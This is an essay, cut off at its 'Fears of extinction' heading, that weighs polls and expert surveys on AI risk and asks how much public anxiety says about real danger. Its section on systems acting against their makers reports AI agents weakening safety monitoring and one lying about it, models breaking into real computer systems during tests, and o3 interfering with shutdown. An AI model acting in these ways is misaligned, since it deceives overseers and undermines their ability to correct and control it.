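*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled in September 2026 said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same overall figure, 63%, from a survey that also let people answer "not sure", as 16% did. If the 64% in the first poll had come largely from people with no real opinion, the "not sure" option should have lowered the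 figure.

Questions about human extinction produce a much wider range of answers. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about future AI systems in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers technology in general. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes The Argument magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks which problems people name when no answers are suggested.

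| Question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| How concerned are you that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | YouGov, March 2026 | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | Jain, June 2026 | 27% said it was likely |
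| What is the country's most important problem? | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% named advances in computers or technology |

Roser fairly concludes from the 73% figure that most Americans believe there is a risk, but the figure doesn't show that they think the risk is large. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI could potentially threaten human survival.

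Gallup's question is about problems the country has now, so it would miss a danger that people expect in twenty years. The Argument's poll doesn't have that limitation, and its result is similar. Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI, and only about 2% thought it was likely and did. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction therefore listed AI, hardly more than the 5% or 6% among everyone else.

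People may fear AI partly because they see no way to influence the outcome. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. He also mentioned the killer robots in the film *The Terminator*, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

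In the September Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing harm. Three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Thirty percent wanted those companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

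Concern about extinction has also become partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same advances in AI, so politics or trust probably affected how they reacted.

### Agreeing with a worry and volunteering one

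People agree with many more worries when shown them than they come up with on their own. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* describes a 2025 survey in which 57% of respondents rated the risks of AI to society as high. Pew then asked those people to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. Another 18% mentioned false information, 17% the difficulty of controlling AI, and 11% crime and other misuse. New Space Economy (2025) adds that 9% mentioned job loss.

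Nine percent of 57% is about 5% of all adults. Job loss looks like a far more common fear when a pollster raises the subject. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. According to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026), that was up from 56% a year earlier, and the share who feared for their own job had risen from 21% to 30%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) got a higher figure, 41% of employed people, by asking about losing hours as well as losing a job.

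The 5% and the 70% come from different questions. Pew asked only people who already rated the risks as high, and asked them for a single main reason, so it missed anyone whose second worry was unemployment. Still, the gap shows that we can learn little about what is on people's minds from a high percentage of "concerned" respondents.

The worry that people volunteered most often has some experimental support. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with only their books, but did 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The study shows that students can learn less when a chatbot does the work for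 them, but it didn't test whether adults who use AI for years become worse at thinking.

### The rest of the world is less worried

Americans' views of AI are not typical. Gallup polled 37 countries and found that in 34 of them more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The polling company Ipsos found a similar result in its 2026 survey of 32 countries, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited and those in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI "make me nervous". RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that 63% of American adults agreed in an early 2026 poll. Such questions tend to overstate a feeling because some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads them.

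*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports from the same Gallup study that wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to be the most fearful about the future. We can't tell from national averages whether the people who use AI are the same people who fear it, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that people think the technologies they enjoy are safer. In a country where half the population uses AI every day, the fear might come mainly from the other half.

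### Do experts share these fears?

The best-known comparison of expert and public views on AI comes from Pew, which surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and released the results in April 2025. The experts lived in the United States and had presented or published work at AI conferences.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
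| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on elections | 9% | 11% |

The experts were much more hopeful than the public overall, but just as pessimistic about false information and elections. Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women.

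Experts' opinions about AI may reflect their interests as well as their knowledge. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), Loakman and Lin asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be allowed to train AI on copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Only 4% of the public said yes, compared with 31% of practitioners. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners may earn more if training data is easy to get. They recruited participants through university mailing lists, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, so the percentages are rough estimates.

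AI researchers are even more divided about catastrophe. A 2023 survey asked them for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Among well-known researchers, Roman Yampolskiy has put the risk at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it practically zero.

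*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Their answers formed two clusters. One group thought of AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and to become hard to control. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

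The experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts would help, but worry could instead be what leads people to read about safety. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted took part, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship programme.

Lay opinions about the risk of extinction from AI can change within an hour. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who leads a research institute that warns of extinction, presented the case from his own book at the event. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability of extinction afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The audience had chosen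 to attend and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, but people new to the subject evidently did not hold their first estimates very firmly.

### Where would AI fall on dread and unknown risk?

No study appears to have rated AI on the full set of qualities that psychologists use to measure dread and unknown risk. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as a very new technology that people see as hard to control, but it bases this on earlier papers and did not measure either quality.

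The closest substitutes are two German studies. In 2023 Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 122 people how likely and how welcome various effects of AI were. According to Loakman and Lin's summary, cybersecurity was the most critical worry once likelihood was taken into account, and people thought threats to their careers and personal lives were unlikely. In a larger study published in 2025, Brauner's group asked 1,100 people to rate 71 possible developments for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Average ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the variation in overall value, and benefit mattered more. The figure is so high partly because it is based on averages, as in the older psychometric studies.

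Polls give some idea of how AI would score. Many Americans think it could be catastrophic, and about eight in ten of those polled in Labow's report said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority. AI is also new, and experts disagree about it. All of this suggests high scores on both factors. But most people use chatbots by choice and without apparent fear, and the harms they mention unprompted, such as laziness and false information, are gradual rather than deadly.

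A single rating of how much people fear "AI" might not mean much. People dreaded nuclear power but not X-rays, and they would probably dread an autonomous weapon but not a spelling checker.

Rafe and colleagues looked instead at how worries combine within individuals. They took nine questions about AI from a Pew survey of 5,255 Americans and used a statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers. It produced four groups, which they named and measured as follows:

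- **Concerned Pragmatists:** 42.8%
- **Extreme Alarm:** 29.1%
- **Moderate Skeptics:** 17.5%
- **AI Ambivalent:** 10.6%

People in the more alarmed groups also thought that speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers were worse problems in their communities. Rafe and colleagues see this as evidence that a person's worldview shapes their reaction to many hazards. It could also mean that some people worry more about everything, or prefer the strongest answers on a questionnaire. Under any of these explanations, part of the fear of AI that polls record reflects people's general outlook or answering habits more than AI itself.

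### An interim score

The most useful early record of Americans' fears about AI is a survey of 2,000 adults by the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. They described 13 problems that AI might cause and asked how likely each was to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. The list included lost jobs, fake content online, cyber attacks, surveillance and AI systems whose values differ from those of humans. The ten years end in 2028, so any assessment of whether these fears came true is provisional until then.

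| Fear | Provisional verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will put many people out of work | Unresolved, with signs of harm to young workers | A fall in total employment that is concentrated in exposed jobs, or a recovery in young people's hiring while AI use keeps growing |
| AI-made fakes will distort elections | Unresolved, although AI-made political material is now common | A reliable measurement of how much such material changes votes |
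| AI systems will act against their makers' intentions | Borne out as a description of behaviour, unresolved as a prediction of large-scale harm | Serious damage traced to such behaviour, or a sustained fall in its frequency as systems improve |
| People will become emotionally dependent on AI | Possible miss | Long-term trials that show whether companions make people lonelier or more ill |
| AI will cause a catastrophe | Unresolved | A catastrophe, or strong evidence that people can control far more capable systems |

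### Jobs

In a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, more respondents disagreed than agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they destroyed. Eight years later, economists have found no mass unemployment that they can attribute to AI. Most of the evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers.

In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Exposed jobs are those whose tasks AI can do or help with, such as programming and customer service. A year earlier the researchers had put the gap at about 13%. They found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

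A gap of 19% doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19% of these jobs, because the gap also grows when people move from exposed jobs to others. If 100 young people work in each group and ten leave exposed jobs for the others, employment is 90 in one group and 110 in the other, a gap of 18%, although everyone still has work. Companies also hired unusually many programmers during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, just before chatbots became popular. The researchers have tried to allow for such changes by comparing younger and older workers within the same firms, but a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring beginners whether or not it uses AI.

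Evidence from other countries is weaker. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but it found no fall in the total number of people employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations where AI can do little, which suggests a weak economy was at least partly responsible.

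As with earlier machines, the fear of mass unemployment should be judged separately from the fear of losing a particular kind of work. Mass unemployment has not happened so far, but the second fear may be coming true for some beginners. That would be a serious harm even if total employment kept growing, because people who can't get a first job in an occupation don't get the experience they need for the next one.

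### Elections

Many people feared AI-made political fakes before such fakes were common. In a late 2023 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 58% of American adults expected AI to increase the spread of false information during the 2024 election.

By the midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns and their supporters had spent $187 million promoting AI-made political advertising, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to figures from the journalism institute Poynter reported by Nieman Lab. Some of it was harmless, such as AI-made pictures in place of stock footage, but some was fabricated, including a monologue that a Senate candidate in Texas never gave. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI.

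Nobody appears to have measured whether these advertisements changed any votes. Research on ordinary advertising suggests that each had a small effect. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck combined 59 experiments on about 34,000 people and found that a typical political advertisement changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point. Fabricated footage might be more persuasive, or it might damage the side that used it once people found out.

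Talking with a chatbot can persuade people more than an advertisement does. In experiments published in 2025, David Rand and colleagues had voters discuss the 2024 presidential election with an AI that argued for one candidate. Likely Trump voters moved about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of an advertisement. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with an AI. In the September 2026 poll that Labow reports, only 21% of adults had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

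The 2023 fear that AI fabrications would sway elections was partly right, because campaigns did spread fabricated material. No one knows whether it changed a result, and finding out will be hard. An effect of half a percentage point could decide a close race but would be almost impossible to detect from the results alone. To measure it, researchers would need to show advertisements in randomly chosen districts and not in others, which campaigns rarely allow.

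### Systems that act against their makers' intentions

Zhang and Dafoe asked about AI whose values do not match human values when the question was still mostly theoretical. In 2026, the leading AI companies reported that their own systems had done things nobody wanted.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, according to Fortune. In two further cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to conceal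 what they had done.

These reports are good evidence that the behaviour occurs, because the companies had little reason to invent it, but they are poor evidence of how often. Outsiders do not know how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, or how many cases the companies missed or chose not to publish. An increase in reports could also reflect better monitoring or the much larger number of agents in use.

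The cases were also much less serious than the worst fears. In most of them, the systems seem to have gone too far to finish an assigned task, and there is little sign that they had long-term aims of their own. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the two monitoring cases. The known damage was limited, so the feared harm to large numbers of people has not happened.

Zhang and Dafoe's respondents answered in 2018, before any of this happened, so they deserve some credit for anticipating it, although the survey had suggested the danger to them. The 73% who were concerned about human survival in September 2026 answered after news of several incidents, so their concern is partly a reaction to that news.

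### Emotional dependence on AI companions

Zhang and Dafoe's list of 13 problems did not include people becoming attached to AI. Other early surveys found related fears. In 2017 Pew asked Americans about robots that would look after elderly people, and 64% expected those people to feel lonelier. In Pew's 2021 survey, 12% of those more concerned than excited about AI said, in their own words, that they worried about a lack of human connection. Respondents mostly seem to have feared that machines would be cold substitutes for people. The problem that later appeared was that some users found them so warm that they became attached to them.

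Specialists had warned of the danger much earlier. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it, but his warning did not lead to widespread public fear.

By February 2026, one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), though such use is not the same as dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's some 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of teenagers who had formed intense relationships with chatbots.

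It is harder to say whether AI companions make people worse off on average. In a 2025 trial, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Other experiments have found that talking to an AI companion makes people feel less lonely straight afterwards. Both results could be true if these conversations relieve loneliness in the short term but give people less reason to see friends over time.

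If later studies show that emotional dependence on AI causes widespread harm, it will count as a harm most people failed to anticipate, because they were worrying about jobs, privacy and fake content while it developed. If the harm is limited to a small number of vulnerable users, it will still have been serious for them, but too rare to compare with tobacco or thalidomide.

### Catastrophe

In 2018, 12% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents thought the long-run result of highly capable AI would be "extremely bad", possibly human extinction. Events since then can't settle whether they were right, because they were judging systems that could do almost any paid work better than a typical person, and a few safe years with weaker systems are weak evidence about those. They are even weaker evidence than the absence of nuclear war, because nuclear weapons already had their full destructive power during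 most of the years without a war.

Some of the claims the fear depends on can be tested sooner. About a third of the experts Field surveyed agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while half expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. In 2025 the research group Palisade told several AI models to solve mathematics problems and to allow themselves to be shut down if a shutdown message appeared. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in seven of 100 runs. Nobody was in danger, and the model may only have been trying to finish the problems. If so, an AI could resist being switched off without valuing its own survival.

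## How much does public anxiety tell us about the risks of AI?

Researchers can test whether today's AI models resist being switched off, but can't yet test the far more capable systems that many people fear. Some people therefore treat widespread worry as a warning sign in itself. Sceptics reply that the public also worried about phonographs and bicycles. The record of past alarms suggests that public worry should raise our estimate of the danger somewhat, but that it is almost useless for judging whether AI could cause human extinction.

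### The argument from past panics

Sceptics rarely write their argument out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People feared many earlier technologies.
2. Most of those fears were wrong.
3. The fear of AI is the same kind of fear.
4. The fear of AI is therefore probably wrong.

The best-known version is about coffee. algon33 reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee. In the version Scott Alexander discusses on his blog Astral Codex Ten, kings and queens once feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, but we now know coffee is safe, so AI will be safe too. Fortune (2023) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, likened the fear of AI to a "moral panic". Lawfare, a website about law and security, makes a similar argument about the elevator, which people greeted with wonder, then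 anxiety, then regulation.

*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) describes a "tech panic cycle" with four stages. At first few people know about a new tool, and few fear it. Then campaigners, threatened industries, journalists and politicians spread alarm until it peaks. Fear declines as people use the tool and find it helpful, and finally the critics move on to something newer. Their examples are printed books, recorded sound and film. American newspapers of the 1920s, for instance, blamed jazz for murder and suicide, and a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro advise governments to wait until the last stage of the cycle before making new rules aimed at generative AI.

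In a Palladium essay on failed predictions of doom, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that since the First World War the public has nearly always expected some technology to destroy civilisation. People feared bombers, then "cobalt bombs" that would make the whole planet radioactive, then overpopulation, exhausted resources and global warming. Each fear lasted twenty or thirty years, and people usually lost interest without anyone having refuted the core argument. Landau-Taylor concludes that people want such stories whether or not they are true, so the popularity of a new one is little reason to believe it. He also says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, and that technology's destructive power keeps growing. His argument for ignoring public fear therefore gives no reason to think that AI is safe.

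In May 2026 LeCun also called warnings about AI "extremely destructive", saying that some high school students had become depressed after reading that AI would cause human extinction (Fortune (2026)). That would be a reason to take care in how warnings are issued, but the warnings could still be accurate.

### Were most of the fears wrong?

One mistaken fear shows only that people are sometimes wrong. Some sceptics argue that because people once wrongly feared coffee, fears about AI are also wrong. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this to arguing that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a kind of fish. To show that a new fear is probably mistaken, sceptics would need to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers such as tobacco. Alexander doubts that anyone has done this.

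How someone found the example also matters. Someone who looks for a foolish fear is certain to find one, so finding one is no evidence about fears in general. A fear picked at random from a complete list would be slight evidence. Alexander admits that people who worry about AI make the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, often points out that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is not evidence about AI in particular.

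Coffee is also a poor example of a mistaken fear, because the kings who feared coffee houses had correctly identified a threat to themselves. In December 1675 Charles II ordered England's coffee houses to close because their customers were spreading scandalous reports about his government. An outcry made him withdraw the order before it took effect. Customers went on discussing politics, and in 1688 Charles's brother James II lost the throne. In July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called a Paris crowd to arms outside the Café de Foy, two days before the storming of the Bastille. Alexander thinks that coffee-house organising contributed to both revolutions, though nobody can show that coffee houses were essential, since plotters could have met in taverns instead.

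Grady and Castro present their examples as more one-sided than they are. The historian James Kraft estimates that about 20,000 American theatre musicians had lost their jobs by 1934, after cinemas replaced live accompaniment with recorded soundtracks. Yet Grady and Castro call the fear that recordings would take musicians' jobs "clearly unfounded" because live shows survived. Acting on that fear, the American Federation of Musicians banned its members from making records in 1942 and lifted the ban in return for royalties, which made up for some of the musicians' losses.

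Grady and Castro accept that many past concerns were legitimate, and that society and markets often adapted to reduce the risks. Laws are one way societies adapt. Safety rules, for example, may be one reason elevators now seem so harmless. Governments that wait for the fear to pass may therefore leave the danger in place, as they did with leaded petrol.

The panic cycle also implies that people will fear AI less as they get used to it. Grady and Castro judged in 2023 that fear was still rising. Since then, many more Americans have used AI, and Americans overall have become more worried about it. Their worry may still fade, but the theory has no set length for each stage, so a few more years of rising fear wouldn't disprove it.

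Mazur's list of health alarms comes closest to one that wasn't compiled to prove a point about panics. He judged more than half of the alarms valid, which is weak support for the claim that most fears are wrong.

### Which technologies does AI resemble?

Grady and Castro compare AI with books, records and films because each made it cheaper to produce or distribute new kinds of content. The comparison makes sense for worries about AI-written novels, but it is much less helpful for judging AI agents that break into computers, because a book can't do anything by itself. Someone who compares AI only with media will find few deaths in the historical record, however dangerous AI is.

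Freitas-Groff (2023) used many different reference classes to estimate the risk that superhuman AI would cause human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, and their average was between about 0.03% and 4%, depending on the averaging method. The table shows four of the classes. Each range in the table runs between two kinds of average, one of which gives more weight to the highest estimates.

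| What AI is compared with | Estimated chance of extinction over 50 years |
|---|---|
| A newly dominant species, such as humans arriving among large animals | 0.5% to 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 2.8% to 3.9% |
| AI accidents so far, extrapolated to a disaster that kills everyone | 0.07% to 0.14% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.0004% to 0.005% |

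The estimate from earlier inventions depends heavily on which ones are judged threatening. None of these inventions has wiped out humanity, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical starting assumption under which, after *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5/(*n* + 1). With no change in the facts about AI, that gives a risk of about 6% if seven past inventions count as threatening and about 0.6% if 81 do.

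In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no suitable reference class for estimating existential risk from AI. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers, but in their view, animal extinctions and industrial accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If they are right, the argument from past panics fails too, because it also depends on AI belonging in a class with earlier technologies.

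Narayanan and Kapoor don't think we can rely on expert judgement to estimate the risks either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least 100 times smaller. It is hard to tell from track records which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which was better.

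This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, including those in the table. But a government that refuses to use probabilities still has to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster, and it can't do that sensibly without a rough idea of how likely the disaster is.

### From alarm to odds

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change someone's opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

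Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Here the claim is that a technology is seriously harmful. The prior odds are the odds before anyone takes the alarm into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Mazur's count of 18 valid alarms and 13 mistaken ones gives posterior odds of 18 to 13, or about 1.4. Dividing this by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio. But the prior odds depend on what share of all comparable technologies, including those that alarmed nobody, were seriously harmful, and no one has counted them. The likelihood ratio varies greatly with the share one assumes.

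| Assumed share of technologies that were seriously harmful | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio implied by Mazur's count |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 12 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 3 |
| 58% | 1.4 | 1 |

The ratio of 3 can be worked out using an example of 1,000 technologies, 300 of them seriously harmful. If people raised alarms about 180 of the harmful technologies and 130 of the 700 harmless ones, matching Mazur's 18 to 13, then they raised alarms about 60% of the harmful technologies and about 19% of the harmless ones, a ratio of slightly more than 3. If 58% of all the technologies were harmful, the same 18 to 13 split would mean that people raised alarms about harmful and harmless technologies at the same rate, so an alarm would not be evidence either way.

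The next table shows what each ratio does to an opinion that someone already holds.

| Chance of serious harm before considering the alarm | After, with a ratio of 1 | After, with a ratio of 3 | After, with a ratio of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 57% |

If public alarm is three times as likely when a technology is seriously harmful as when it is not, an alarm is worth taking into account, but it does not make an unlikely danger likely. It should raise a 10% estimate of the chance of serious harm to 25%, but a 1% estimate only to 3%.

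The calculation also shows a weakness in the argument from past panics. Suppose only 1% of technologies are seriously harmful and the ratio is 12. Nearly nine in ten alarms would be false, as the sceptics say, but an alarm would still raise the estimated probability of serious harm from 1% to about 11%. A fear that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on if the harm would be large enough.

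An alarm would be reassuring only if harmless technologies caused alarm more often than harmful ones (a ratio below 1). On Mazur's figures, that would be true only if more than 58% of comparable technologies were seriously harmful, which few sceptics would want to argue.

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of the risk from AI. Mazur's alarms were all about health, and most concerned a specific claim, such as that a drug harmed unborn babies, whereas many people who worry about AI have no single harm in mind. His sample is also tiny. If 30% of technologies were harmful, the statistical uncertainty in his count alone would allow a ratio from about 1.6 to 6.6. According to the review of his book in Resources, odds are not a reliable guide to a single case.

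### Why a hundred million worried people are not a hundred million witnesses

If many people reach the same conclusion independently, their combined opinion can be very strong evidence. Suppose each person's worry is only weak evidence of a risk, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The ratios for independent judgments multiply, so 100 such people would have a combined ratio of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. That would raise a 1% probability to about 99%.

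But people who worry about AI have read many of the same news stories and watched the same films. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much this matters when people vote on a question. If there are *n* voters and the correlation between any two of them is γ, the group's vote is only as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* – 1)γ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. A hundred million voters are also worth about ten, because the figure can never exceed 1/γ. Ten independent people with a ratio of 1.1 each have a combined ratio of only 2.6. This is a rough comparison, since the formula describes how much a vote varies and not how likelihood ratios combine, but it shows how quickly the evidence shrinks.

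*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that dependent sources are worth no more than a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

The problem is worse if the shared influence is misleading. According to *Odds Law*, a large enough majority will still get the right answer if the influence only adds noise. But if it can make most people wrong at once, adding more voters can't raise the majority's accuracy above a certain limit. Films about murderous robots might have this effect on opinions about AI, and so might years of reassuring advertisements, though these would push people's errors the other way.

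People can make the same errors without talking to one another. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that people who decide separately often rely on similar information, and that social influence can then make their shared errors worse. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites a 2011 experiment in which Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 Swiss students to estimate quantities such as the length of a border. Students who saw other people's guesses gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

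A poll of 2,000 people can accurately measure how many Americans are worried about AI. Polling more people, even two million, wouldn't make the poll an equally accurate measure of how dangerous AI is.

Public fear is also weaker evidence for someone who already knows what experts think. Suppose that experts warn about 80% of dangerous technologies and 20% of safe ones, and that the public comes to fear 75% of the technologies that experts warn about and 25% of the others. The public would then fear 65% of dangerous technologies and 35% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Someone who began with a 10% estimate of the danger and heard only about the public's fear should raise it to 17%. Someone who heard about the experts' warning should instead raise it to 31%, and should not change it after learning that the public is afraid too, because in this example the public reacts only to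 the experts.

Palladium describes a similar process, a long "game of telephone" in which activists, journalists and novelists pass on a few intellectuals' warnings and drop the qualifications. But the American public is much more worried about AI than most AI experts are, so it is not simply repeating what they think. Some of the extra worry may come from frightening stories or from the minority of experts who are most alarmed. The rest could come from things that ordinary people know and experts don't.

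### What lay people may know that experts don't

After the Chernobyl accident, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. In June 1986 the British government restricted the sale of sheep there and said the problem would last about three weeks. Government scientists had assumed the soil would bind the radioactive caesium, as clay does, but in the hills' peaty soil plants could still absorb it. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

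The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they had noticed mistakes the scientists missed. In one experiment, the scientists fenced in sheep on plots treated with a mineral meant to absorb caesium. The farmers, who knew much less about radiation than the scientists but much more about sheep, warned that hill sheep lose condition when fenced in, which would spoil the results. According to Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason.

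Lay people have similar knowledge of some effects of AI. A teacher may notice that pupils can no longer write an essay unaided before researchers study the problem, and a graduate who applies for a hundred jobs learns something about hiring. Their reports are more informative if they come from many places and people noticed the problem before it was in the news. Even then, personal experience is a poor guide to causes, as the MMR scare showed.

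A lorry driver who fears losing work to self-driving trucks may know better than a programmer what the job involves. But the driver has no such advantage in judging whether AI could kill everyone, because nobody has first-hand experience of superintelligent AI.

Lay people can also judge whether those who reassure them have something to gain, as General Motors did from leaded petrol. Andreessen has money in the AI companies he defends, which is a reason to check his claims. Grady and Castro make the same complaint about people who warn about AI. They say that alarm attracts donations, and that a non-profit set up by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could end humanity, received nearly $15 million from one funder between 2016 and 2020. Distrust of a company is some evidence about whether it would admit to a problem or fix it, but hardly any evidence about whether the problem exists.

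Experts have no special authority on questions of value. An economist can estimate how many illustrators will lose work to AI, but not whether cheaper pictures are worth that loss. If most people today don't want to live among AI companions and AI-made art, their unhappiness is part of the harm, and public anxiety is direct evidence of it, because nobody knows better than they do what they want. It is uncertain evidence about the long run, since people's values may change.

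### Fears of extinction

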